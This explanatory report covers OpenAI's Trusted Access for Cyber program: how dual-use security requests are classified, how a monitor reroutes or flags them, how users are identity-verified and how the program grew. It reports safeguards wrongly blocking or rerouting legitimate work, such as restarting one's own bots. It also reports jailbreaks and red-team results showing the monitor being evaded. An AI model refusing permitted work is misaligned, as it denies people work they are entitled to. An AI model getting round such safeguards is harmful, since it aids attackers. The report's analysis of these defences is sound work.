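# OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and its expansion to thousands of defenders in April 2026

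## What is Trusted Access for Cyber, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) is an OpenAI program that checks the identity of people who defend computer systems, then gives them AI models that refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI started it as a pilot on 5 February 2026, the same day it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It expanded the program in April and made it part of Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products, in May. The program responds to the fact that people who protect systems and people who break into them do much of the same work and ask for much of the same help.

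### One request, two kinds of asker

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. An exploit is code that uses the flaw. Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can repair it, and engineers often write a working exploit to show that the flaw is serious or that a repair has closed it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to patch the code or warn whoever maintains it, but an attacker who has copied a company's code can send the model exactly the same text. Requests like this are dual-use, meaning the answer could serve defense or attack.

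Defenders and intruders share techniques well beyond bug-hunting. Intruders need to do reconnaissance, adapt known exploits and fuzz programs (feed them malformed input until something breaks). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), one of the safety documents the company publishes with its models, lists the same techniques among those defenders need to check patches and handle break-ins.

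In December 2025, Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to study React2Shell, a critical flaw in the web-development toolkit React. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) reports that he first asked the model to read the patch and work out what it fixed, without success. He then had it set up a local test environment, look for ways in and fuzz the software. While trying to reproduce the known attack, the model found odd behavior that led him, within a week, to previously unknown vulnerabilities, which he reported to the React team. Until he sent that report, an attacker's session could have looked just like his. Later safeguards did block this kind of work. When OpenAI asked the default version of a newer model, GPT-5.5, for a proof-of-concept exploit for React2Shell, it received a notice that the system had flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity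 risk.

### Why GPT-5.3-Codex set off new safeguards

OpenAI could tolerate this ambiguity while its models were only moderately good at breaking into computer systems, but they improved sharply during 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system to retrieve a hidden string. The company wrote that it would from then on plan as though each new model might reach the High level for cybersecurity.

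High is a term from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for tracking AI abilities that could lead to severe harm. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale, by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI has committed not to release a High model without safeguards, and Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, noted that the framework mentions a trusted access program as one possible safeguard.

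Whether GPT-5.3-Codex really belonged at that level, OpenAI did not know. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports three sets of tests, each with its own threshold:

- On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On CVE-Bench, which measures how consistently a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications, it scored 90% against the predecessor's 87%.
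- On Cyber Range, a set of 15 multi-step attacks on simulated networks, it passed 12 where the predecessor had passed 8. A pass meant at least one success in 16 tries.

No earlier model had cleared all three thresholds. OpenAI regards clearing them as necessary for High but not sufficient, since the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack. There was also evidence against a High rating. Irregular, an outside lab that tests AI models for security risks, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, its test of planning and carrying out multi-stage operations. OpenAI said it could not rule out High, so it would treat the model as High. The accurate description is therefore "treated as High". CEO Sam Altman omitted this uncertainty that day when he said, in a statement quoted by Goldman, that this was the first model that "hits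 'high'".

Enterprise DNA (2026) incorrectly described GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, as the first OpenAI model to reach High. About six months earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) had called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model the company classifies as High for cybersecurity.

### What happened to a request in February 2026

That month, a developer using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could ask GPT-5.3-Codex to find a flaw in a program and write an exploit for it. OpenAI's system card describes several layers of control that applied to such a request.

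OpenAI started with the model's own training, for which it had sorted security requests into three classes. Low-risk dual-use requests are educational or plainly legitimate but might still help an attacker a little. High-risk dual-use requests involve things like complex exploitation, large-scale scanning, or having the model hunt for vulnerabilities on its own. Harmful actions go beyond dual use and involve working malware, stolen credentials, or data taken from somebody else's system. OpenAI trained the model to answer low-risk requests in full and to refuse or deflect harmful ones. For high-risk requests, the model was supposed to help as much as it could while leaving out the dangerous part.

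A monitor separate from the model checked exchanges in two stages. First, a fast classifier determined only whether an exchange concerned cybersecurity, with its threshold set to catch at least 90% of such material. A slower reasoning model then assigned each exchange it caught to one of the three classes.

If the monitor found high risk, the system could send the work to another model, so the developer still got an answer. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for Codex users, identifies this fallback as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI considered less capable in security. The reasoning version of GPT-5.2 passed 7 Cyber Range scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10, out of the 11 for which OpenAI reported results for both. But in Irregular's tests, also reported in OpenAI's system card, the same version of GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5.3-Codex on simulated network attacks (100% to 86%) and vulnerability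 research (80% to 72%). Irregular ran the two models in different software setups, so the comparison is loose, but it does not suggest that rerouting did much to limit a determined attacker.

OpenAI also counted flags toward a running tally of each user's risk, with strikes and, for some cases, review by human experts. It could then warn the user, restrict access to the strongest security capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. In February the checks applied mostly to whole accounts rather than single requests, so a developer flagged by mistake could lose GPT-5.3-Codex for unrelated work too. OpenAI told these users that they could regain access to the model by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, and that it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases.

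### False alarms, and misses

OpenAI's published figures show that the reasoning monitor did not work very well. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of risky material that the monitor catches.

| What the monitor examined | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About 63% of the flags on prompts and 76% of those on answers were false alarms. The test set was deliberately hard, with attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between low and high risk. The share of false alarms among flags might be lower on ordinary traffic, because most real requests are easier to classify. It might also be higher, because attackers are rare and even a small error rate among many honest users can produce more false flags than true ones. OpenAI acknowledged that it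 had favored recall over precision and that the system would sometimes block low-risk use by accident. It expected the safeguards to affect only a very small portion of traffic but didn't give a number.

The first complaints came within days. On 12 February a paying Codex user posted to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the heading *Ask HN* (2026). Codex had worked normally all morning, but in the afternoon it slowed down and began to feel different. The user switched on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was producing the responses. According to a further note on the post, the rerouting came back even after the user had verified their identity with OpenAI. If so, verification, the advertised remedy, did not always work. But this is one person's account, and it doesn't include what the user was working on, so it isn't enough to show that the monitor made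 a mistake.

In late February, one developer reported that the warning about high-risk cybersecurity activity kept appearing when they asked to restart bots on their own machine, which is not security work. Users at the time attributed some of the February flags to a bug, since fixed, rather than to the classifiers' ordinary errors. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of the false alarms came from each cause.

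Much of the anger was about OpenAI rerouting users without telling them. At launch, only a test version of Codex's command-line program notified users when the system had rerouted them. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quoted a notice in which OpenAI promised such messages throughout the product, and accused the company of "clawing" back the model with "false triggers". A poster in another thread, *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, complained of having to supply a government ID and a selfie video on top of paying $2,400 a year. These posts overstate the rule. OpenAI said that anyone who logged in had the model's full capabilities by default and that only people who often used high-risk functions had to verify themselves, though this would have been little comfort to developers flagged by mistake.

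OpenAI could not simply loosen the monitor, because it was already letting too much through. In 2,151 hours of testing, hired testers found 132 dangerous exchanges that the monitor should have blocked. In a separate 1,375-hour exercise, testers produced six universal jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that defeat the safeguards on every request in a test set. The UK government's AI Security Institute built its own jailbreak in about ten hours. That jailbreak worked on roughly 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts per request.

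The strongest reason for the program is that honest developers and attackers can send the same requests. OpenAI could not make its monitor stricter without shutting out more honest developers, or relax it without helping more attackers. Better classifiers can ease that trade-off, but they cannot remove it when the requests are identical. Telling the two groups apart then requires information from outside the conversation, and OpenAI chose to use the user's identity.

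### From grants to a pilot

OpenAI first tried to attract defenders with funding. Its *Cybersecurity Grant Program*, launched in 2023, offered $1 million in increments of $10,000, as cash or as credits for using the company's models, and excluded offensive-security projects. A grant committee can exclude such projects because it reads each proposal and knows who sent it. This is much harder for a model that answers requests one at a time, especially since a lot of defensive work uses offensive techniques.

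OpenAI introduced the idea of selective access on 10 December 2025, when it wrote that it would soon offer "tiered access to enhanced capabilities" to qualifying customers working on defense. Eight days later it released GPT-5.2-Codex and announced an invite-only pilot for security professionals with a record of reporting flaws responsibly and organizations with a clear professional need. Such teams were getting refusals when they used models to imitate attackers, analyze malware or stress-test critical infrastructure. OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex's performance too inconsistent to reach the High capability level, so it was building the access scheme slightly before the model that would need it.

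The pilot of 5 February 2026 opened the door wider, and came with $10 million in API credits for defensive work. There were now three ways in:

- An individual could verify their identity on a ChatGPT web page.
- A company could ask its OpenAI representative for trusted access covering a whole team by default.
- Security researchers and teams who needed models more permissive than GPT-5.3-Codex could express interest in an invite-only program.

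Individual verification and team access let users keep using GPT-5.3-Codex for risky-looking work without the system rerouting it to GPT-5.2. Only the invite-only route gave access to different, cyber-permissive models, and OpenAI later described the partners in that route as "a limited set of organizations".

OpenAI said it would support several uses that an outsider might mistake for attacks, including penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), exploiting vulnerabilities, research into evading detection tools, and reverse engineering malware. It still prohibited members from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems without authorization. Members who frequently sought help with harmful actions could lose their access.

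OpenAI's February documents did not make clear how big the program should become, because they gave two aims without ranking them. OpenAI wrote on its help page that its goal was "for very few users to need to join". That makes sense if TAC was mainly a remedy for false alarms, since better classifiers would leave fewer people in need of it. In the launch announcement, OpenAI also said that it expected other developers, including those who release models for anyone to download, to offer similar capabilities soon, and that it wanted defenders to have its best models and tools first. On that reasoning, a program with very few members would fall short.

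## What changed in April 2026, and how many people were let in?

On 14 April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was "scaling up" the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. OpenAI also added tiers above the basic one for users willing to do more to prove that they were defenders, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.4 that it had trained to refuse fewer security requests.

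Everyone OpenAI approved would get its existing models, with safeguards less likely to interrupt dual-use work. People already in the program could ask for a higher tier, and the highest tiers included GPT-5.4-Cyber. Because that model was more permissive, OpenAI started by offering it to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

Two days later OpenAI named its first participants. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 companies, eight of them financial firms and the rest technology and security companies. It doesn't give each company's tier, so it doesn't show which ones were using GPT-5.4-Cyber. The only recipients of the model that OpenAI identified were two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute, which received it to test its abilities and safeguards.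 OpenAI also named four recipients of the API credits it had promised in February.

| | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Pilot | Program that OpenAI was expanding |
| Scale | No membership figure | "Thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams |
| Routes | Identity check for individuals; request through an OpenAI representative for companies; invite-only program for researchers and teams with greater needs | Identity check for individuals; request for companies; further application for higher tiers |
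| Models | GPT-5.3-Codex without rerouting; unnamed, more permissive models for invited partners | Existing models with fewer refusals; GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers |

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes ordinary routes into the program that were much the same as in February. The higher tiers were also less new than they look, since the pilot already had an invite-only route. In April, users who wanted a more permissive model had to request it as a second step, after joining by the ordinary route. That model now also had a name and a public description.

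### A week after Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic, a rival AI company, had announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Reuters' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival's announcement of AI model* (2026), Mythos had found "thousands" of major vulnerabilities in operating systems, web browsers and other software. Anthropic gave it to only about 40 organizations. Many people, including the software developer Simon Willison, took OpenAI's announcement as a reply. Willison's blog post *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's own post, said GPT-5.4-Cyber appeared to be "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos".

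The dates support this only in part. OpenAI had promised tiered access in December 2025 and had been running the pilot for two months. On 9 April, two days after Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported from an unnamed source that OpenAI was "finalizing" a product with advanced cybersecurity capabilities for a small set of partners. Axios later corrected the story to say that this product was separate from OpenAI's next general model, then known as Spud. OpenAI is unlikely to have conceived, trained and nearly finished a new variant in two days. Mythos may still have affected the launch date, or how heavily OpenAI publicized the program, but OpenAI has published nothing that confirms this or rules it out.

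OpenAI gave a different reason for acting in April. It expected to release more capable models "over the next few months". It wrote that its current safeguards were good enough to release its current models broadly, and that it expected versions of those safeguards to be sufficient for the stronger models that came next. But it said models trained to be permissive about security work would need tighter control.

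OpenAI released GPT-5.5 little more than a week after the April expansion and about two weeks before it published *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) on 7 May. Approved members could use the new model with fewer refusals, so someone who joined on 14 April for "existing models" could have had a considerably stronger one by the end of the month without applying for a higher tier.

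### Two groups that news reports ran together

The thousands of people in OpenAI's opening sentence were to join the program as a whole, while only a much smaller group was to start with GPT-5.4-Cyber. Khaleej Times' version of the Reuters story, *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model*, described the model's limited release and the wider enrolment separately. Other outlets merged the two. Neowin wrote in May that OpenAI had broadened access to "its security-focused model for thousands of developers", although OpenAI had not announced this.

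Some of the confusion may have come from OpenAI itself. Rachel Metz's Bloomberg article, *OpenAI releases cyber model to limited group in race with Anthropic's Mythos*, reported that OpenAI would let hundreds of users test the new model at first, then thousands "in the coming weeks". The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity* combined a similar timetable with the enrolment figures, giving a few hundred users first, then thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's post mentions neither the initial hundreds of users nor the timetable. These details may come from a briefing, because OpenAI staff also spoke to reporters that day.

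If Metz's account is right, OpenAI at one point intended to give GPT-5.4-Cyber itself to thousands of people within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* was vaguer. It said that wider availability of the model would "scale over time" and that OpenAI expected onboarding to take a while because it had to review and verify users.

There is no sign that the model reached thousands. A week after the launch, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) described a "dual-track" approach, with one version of the model widely available under strong safeguards and a more permissive one for defenders in the program. But most people in the program did not automatically get the permissive version. In its May post, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most defensive work and offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, the next permissive model, as a limited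 preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. By June, OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* said that approval did not automatically include GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Government access shows how slowly the smaller group could grow. On 14 April OpenAI told reporters that it was not yet offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US agencies, though they were in talks. CAISI had the model by 16 April, but to evaluate it rather than to defend government networks. On 21 April OpenAI demonstrated it to about 50 federal cyber defense practitioners in Washington. A source told Axios that government applicants were going through the same vetting as commercial customers. OpenAI also began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to get them vetted and signed up. The people at these briefings were potential users, and attending did not enroll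 them.

### Was the announcement hard to follow?

Willison called OpenAI's announcement "difficult to follow" and noted that much of it covered the company's past security work and its wish to democratize access. He also pointed out that anyone who wanted the best tools still had to fill in an extra Google form, which didn't feel very different to him from Anthropic's selective program.

His complaint is mostly justified. OpenAI put the enrolment figures and the new model in its first paragraph, where a hurried reader would find them. But it mentioned the thousands of defenders and GPT-5.4-Cyber two sentences apart there, without indicating that most of those defenders would not get the model. The explanation comes after three principles and a long account of OpenAI's strategy, including its earlier grants, safety training and code-scanning product. The sentence on what every approved customer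 receives is near the end.

OpenAI's April post also mentioned "additional tiers" and "the highest tiers" without listing them, naming them or saying what each required, so readers couldn't tell how many tiers there were or whether a given applicant was likely to qualify for one. OpenAI explained access much more clearly in its May post, which had a table of three levels showing what changed at each and what work it was for, and examples of how models at different levels answered the same request. Those levels used newer models, so they don't necessarily match the April tiers, but OpenAI could have published a similar table in April.

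Willison was right about how the extra form worked. OpenAI invited members to "express interest" in higher tiers and did not promise to admit applicants. The self-service check he mentioned, in which a user submits a photo of a government ID, led only to the basic tier.

### What "thousands" meant in April

"Scaling up to thousands" can mean that the program already has thousands of members or that OpenAI intends it to. The second reading is safer, because OpenAI did not write in either April post that it had already approved thousands. Most reporters also described a plan. Axios wrote that OpenAI "plans to expand" to those numbers, provided that users completed verification checks. PYMNTS also called it a plan, and SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that OpenAI was "targeting" thousands of defenders and hundreds of teams.

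Neither post gives an exact count or a deadline. OpenAI didn't publish how many applications it had received or rejected, so nobody outside the company could calculate an acceptance rate. The nearest thing to a timetable is Metz's "coming weeks", which referred to use of the new model rather than to membership as a whole.

OpenAI had also given no membership figure for the pilot, so there is no baseline for measuring the expansion. It may have multiplied a small membership many times, or thousands of people may already have passed the automated check before 14 April.

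It is also hard to tell how many people the teams included, because OpenAI did not give a typical team size. Hundreds of five-person teams would add up to a few thousand people at most, while hundreds of departments at large banks could bring in far more people than the individual route. The April figures are best treated as order-of-magnitude targets.

### The September count

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced $1 billion in subsidized access and support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). It said that thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces "already use Daybreak". There was probably real growth after April, but comparing the 2,000 with April's "hundreds of teams" can't show how much.

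Trusted Access for Cyber became part of Daybreak in May, and in August OpenAI reorganized access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Blue as general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work and Red as specialized cybersecurity models. OpenAI did not break the September figure down by tier, so it doesn't show how many people had access to the more permissive models.

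Under the ordinary rules, members could not pass their trusted access on to outside customers. But in June OpenAI started a partner program that let participating security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the products and services they sell, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported. OpenAI has not said whether its September count includes people who use the models through a vendor.

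The units also changed. In April OpenAI listed individuals and teams separately. In September it counted defenders "across" organizations and workspaces. A workspace is a shared account that may cover all or part of a company, so one organization could presumably have several. Approved individuals could also join Daybreak, but it isn't clear whether the total includes people working alone. The April figure was about people verified for access, whether or not they used it, so some might never have sent a security request.

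The September wording is not very informative about the number of people, either. If each of the 2,000 organizations and workspaces had only one user, there would already be "thousands" of defenders. If "thousands" means fewer than 10,000, the average is below five users per organization or workspace, which would be surprisingly low for a program whose early members included several of the largest American banks. Many of the workspaces may have been very small, or OpenAI may have used "thousands" loosely for a larger number.

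Still, the figure is good evidence that approvals had gone well beyond a small pilot. If OpenAI's count is accurate and most of the 2,000 are separate organizations, OpenAI had passed "hundreds of teams" by September under almost any definition of a team. It is still unknown whether OpenAI had also verified thousands of individuals through the April route, and by what date. OpenAI again did not say how many applications it had received or rejected.

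This appears to be the newest membership count. In November the program's web page, OpenAI's *Daybreak*, gave totals for open-source projects under review and patches produced, but not for members. On 17 November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reported that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a month. That figure can't be converted into a number of defenders, because a few automated systems running all day could account for much of it.

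## How did OpenAI check who was asking?

OpenAI required individuals to prove their identity with a government document. Organizations had to describe their security work, accept extra contract terms and take responsibility for the employees who would use the models. In April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) listed the same two routes as the February pilot. OpenAI rewrote its instructions several times after that. The most detailed versions date from June to November, so people who applied in April probably went through fewer steps.

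### The individual route

Willison noted that in April, Persona, an outside identity-checking company, processed the photo of each applicant's government ID. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported in July that OpenAI also used know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks use to verify customers' identities, and "additional trust signals such as device health". Device health usually means things like whether a phone or computer has current software and no sign of tampering. Checking it can help distinguish a real person on their own machine from a fraudster running many accounts, but it can't confirm what the applicant does for work.

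Passing Persona's check did not guarantee approval, because OpenAI made the final decision itself. In early June OpenAI told applicants that it considered identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. By November OpenAI had published a checklist for individuals:

1. Sign in to the account that will have access and open the setup page.
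2. Turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter sign-in setting, and register at least two sign-in methods, including a physical security key.
3. Save the recovery keys and sign in again.
4. Complete the identity check.
5. Choose which physical key or keys to use for the program.
6. Look up the result.

OpenAI added a warning that completing the security setup and identity check did not guarantee access. It also required anyone starting the identity check to have a paid plan, a physical key and the security setting, which did not yet exist in mid-April.

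These standard steps established who applicants were and secured their accounts, but didn't require them to show that they worked in security, name an employer, or list the systems they were allowed to test. OpenAI said it might ask about an applicant's work during its review, so some individuals may have had to supply more information.

In its April announcement, OpenAI said it wanted "clear, objective criteria" to avoid deciding arbitrarily who got access, and that it planned to automate the process over time. An ID check suits that aim, but an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity is much less objective. Fair-minded reviewers could easily disagree about it, and a beginner who had never reported a flaw would struggle to demonstrate it. OpenAI did not explain how it weighed the factors, so a rejected applicant could not tell whether the problem was the document, the device or the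 stated purpose.

### The organization route

In June OpenAI told applicants that it might ask about their organization's cybersecurity capabilities, the defensive work they wanted help with and the OpenAI workspace they expected to use. It could also ask for any other information it needed to judge whether they were eligible.

By August, companies could apply through an online form. OpenAI asked for details of the organization, its main contact, its existing relationship with OpenAI and its plans for using the program. The person who submitted the form then went through a short identity check, which included a government ID and basic company information. By November, the form was titled *Request Daybreak Access* and began with a question about whether the applicant was a government body or was working for one.

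If OpenAI approved a company's request, it granted access to a particular internal workspace or project, and the company's administrators then switched on access for the right employees. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* limits use through Codex to approved members of the workspace named in OpenAI's confirmation. OpenAI said a company-level review could replace individual identity checks, so it relied heavily on employers to know their own staff.

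The employer also accepted legal responsibility for them. OpenAI's Participant Addendum, a set of extra contract terms, read as follows in August (companies that joined in April may have signed something different):

- **Accuracy.** The company guaranteed that its answers were true and promised to report material changes. A false answer counted as a material breach of contract.
- **Credentials.** The company was responsible for everything anyone did with its approved user accounts and API keys. It could not share them with outsiders, and it had to tell OpenAI immediately if it suspected misuse.
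- **Suspension.** OpenAI could suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", without a refund, or demand more documents before letting the company continue.
- **Indemnity.** If someone used the company's credentials in breach of the addendum and a third party made OpenAI pay for the harm, the company had to cover the damages and legal fees. The liability limits in its main contract with OpenAI did not apply. Government bodies that cannot legally accept such a term were exempt.

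If an employee used a trusted account to break into a supplier's network and the supplier successfully sued OpenAI, the employer would have to cover the bill, with no cap. Those terms give a large bank a strong reason to supervise its staff, but a shell company set up to obtain access has little to lose. For such applicants, OpenAI depended on its review before approval and its monitoring afterwards.

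### From passkeys to physical keys

Anyone who stole a verified defender's login would also have fewer requests refused. OpenAI tightened its sign-in rules in two stages to make this harder, though published accounts give different dates for them.

OpenAI announced the first stage on 30 April in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026). From 1 June, individual members who used its most capable and permissive cybersecurity models would have to turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and requires passkeys. With a passkey, the user's device proves to the website that it holds a secret key without sending the key itself. At this stage the passkey could be stored in software, such as a password manager that copies it between devices. Organizations could instead attest that their own single sign-on system resisted phishing, the use of fake messages or websites to steal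 logins.

The second stage required a physical key. On 12 July, Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* that individual members without one would return to default model access on 1 September. Four days later, Mitchell (2026) wrote in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* that members "must now" use such keys, but the requirement had not yet taken effect. On 10 August, OpenAI still said it would begin on 1 September, and its troubleshooting page from that month gave existing members the same deadline.

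On 1 September the security-key maker Yubico (2026) announced that the requirement had taken effect for "all" members, although OpenAI had imposed it only on individuals. According to OpenAI's later help pages, existing individual members have until 1 October. OpenAI most likely started enforcing the rule for new applicants on 1 September and gave existing members another month.

| When OpenAI set the rule | What it required | Whom it covered | Deadline |
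|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2026 | Advanced Account Security, with software or hardware passkeys | Individuals using the most permissive models | 1 June |
| By 12 July 2026 | Advanced Account Security and a physical key | All individual members | 1 September |
| After the August notices | The same | Existing individual members | 1 October |

In November OpenAI required security keys to be models with current certification under FIDO2, the technical standard for such devices. The secret stored on the key had to be impossible to export, and the key had to supply signed information about its model when the member registered it. OpenAI ruled out two TrustKey models by name.

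Members also took on more risk of locking themselves out. OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security* warns that the setting turns off account recovery by email and text message. A member who loses every sign-in method can use a saved recovery key, then has to wait 48 hours. If they also lost their recovery keys, they may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff cannot reset it.

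### What a key can stop

A physical key is very good at stopping phishing. The FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, from the industry body behind the standard, explains that the key checks whether the site asking for a login is the real one. A convincing copy of ChatGPT's sign-in page may fool a member, but the key will not work there. Nobody can copy the secret off the key remotely, either, so stolen accounts would be harder to sell. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* makes the same argument. Yubico sells keys to OpenAI's users and the FIDO Alliance promotes the technology, but their argument that keys stop phishing is sound.

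OpenAI's rules may have weakened the protection somewhat. Individual members had to register at least one physical key, but they could keep other passkeys for signing in, including ones stored on a phone or in a password manager. If a member could open the same trusted account with a synced passkey, an attacker who broke into the password manager might get in without the physical key. OpenAI also had members choose which physical keys to use for Daybreak, so it may have required one of those at some later point, but its instructions are unclear on this.

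A key is less effective against deliberate sharing. It stops a member from sharing access by sending a friend a password, but the member can still hand over the key or register a second one and give that away. It also offers little protection once malicious software controls a computer on which the member has already signed in. OpenAI shortened sign-in sessions to limit that damage.

Organizations had a different weak point because their software often connects to OpenAI's models with an API key, a string of text that anyone can copy. The addendum's reporting duty applies to those keys, but it only helps after a company notices a problem. For GPT-6 Cyber, a later specialized model, OpenAI also accepted requests only from approved network addresses, so a copied key would be much less useful elsewhere.

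### Rejections that nobody would explain

Some applicants said OpenAI turned them down after they had completed Persona's check. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described trying four or five times and getting the same message, that OpenAI could not verify their identity or that the account was ineligible. The page kept inviting them to retry, which they took as evidence of a bug. A teammate gained access after a few attempts on different devices. The researcher suspected the trouble arose because they had first applied through the organization form by mistake.

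An OpenAI support agent replied that staff could not override or explain the result, and that the program allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI's August troubleshooting page stated the same policy. By November, applicants could try again if the system offered them another attempt, but support staff still could not change a decision or describe the checks behind it.

OpenAI may keep secret which check an applicant failed because a fraudster could use that information to fix the problem. But honest applicants need it too, and without it neither they nor anyone else outside OpenAI can tell a correct rejection from a software fault.

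A contributor to *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* recorded the traffic between their browser and OpenAI's servers to investigate a failed identity check. OpenAI's system listed the account and its paid plan as eligible both before and after the check, but afterwards it marked the verification as "failed". The contributor noted that Persona's closing screen had confirmed only that they had completed the form, not that they had passed, and that the recording could not capture Persona's actual result. They asked OpenAI to compare that result with its own record. According to the post, several support agents answered by restating the policy on appeals.

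The same caution applies to other people's written reports that Persona had approved them. Some may have seen a completion screen and assumed they had passed.

The new security rules also caused a problem for at least one existing member. Another person in that thread had been a member since mid-April through a work email address, which they wrote was ineligible for Advanced Account Security. OpenAI does not offer the feature to accounts on a domain that an organization has verified and claimed, or to accounts that an enterprise manages. The member wrote that OpenAI support suggested a personal account. They created one and completed Persona's check, but got the rejection message as the deadline approached.

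In a third thread, *Trusted Access cyber verification error*, people who had already passed verification said they had lost access. One contributor found that OpenAI's system was rejecting them before it opened a case with Persona, so nobody examined their ID. The contributor, who was on a free plan, wondered whether that was the cause. It may well have been, because OpenAI later listed a paid plan as a requirement. But it would not explain every complaint, because users on two paid plans reported similar errors, and some of the free users said they had canceled paid subscriptions only after the trouble started.

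These individual reports, mostly from a support forum, show that the process failed some applicants or left them unable to tell why it had rejected them. The reports can't be used to estimate how often this happened, because people who got through without trouble had little reason to post.

By August, OpenAI had told users that it had "corrected a technical issue" in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It apologized and asked people who had received an email about the problem to reapply under the current rules, but did not promise to restore their access. It did not describe the issue or say how many accounts it had affected.

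OpenAI responded by taking access away, which suggests that the system had let people in without checking them properly. If it had wrongly rejected people, OpenAI would presumably have restored their access. So this was probably a different fault from the one most forum users complained about, and a more worrying one, because the program relaxes safeguards for people whose identity it has verified. Some of those who lost access may still have been legitimate defenders who would have passed a proper check.

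### What an ID cannot show

In May, OpenAI wrote that wider access required more confidence in who was using a model, what systems they were targeting and whether the work was authorized. Even a flawless identity check would have helped only with the first. A passport doesn't show whether a particular client has signed a contract with a penetration tester, or whether an employee has decided to rob their employer.

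On its application form for organizations, OpenAI wrote that its requests for extra information were "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but would reduce the risk when combined with other safeguards. In April it described access as based on "verification, trust signals, and accountability".

When it released GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI described other safeguards, including real-time checks, continuous monitoring, action against whole accounts and protections trained into the model. For its most capable cybersecurity models in the API, OpenAI said that it could temporarily limit access while it reviewed suspicious activity, and that this would sometimes affect legitimate research.

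Checking identity makes monitoring more useful because it makes bans harder to evade and gives investigators a name to start from. If OpenAI bans an anonymous attacker, they can open another account within minutes, but someone whose passport is on file needs another identity. This should deter people who have a career to protect or who live where the police might act. It is a weaker deterrent for a criminal who can buy stolen documents or pay someone else to take the check, and weaker still for an intelligence agency that can issue its own documents.

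Monitoring is still difficult because honest and hostile requests can look the same. A long record is more useful than a single message because it may show that a supposed defender keeps moving from one unrelated company's network to another. But a patient attacker with one target could look much like a tester with one client. OpenAI also relaxed some of its automatic blocking for approved members, so it depended more on admitting the right people and noticing misuse quickly.

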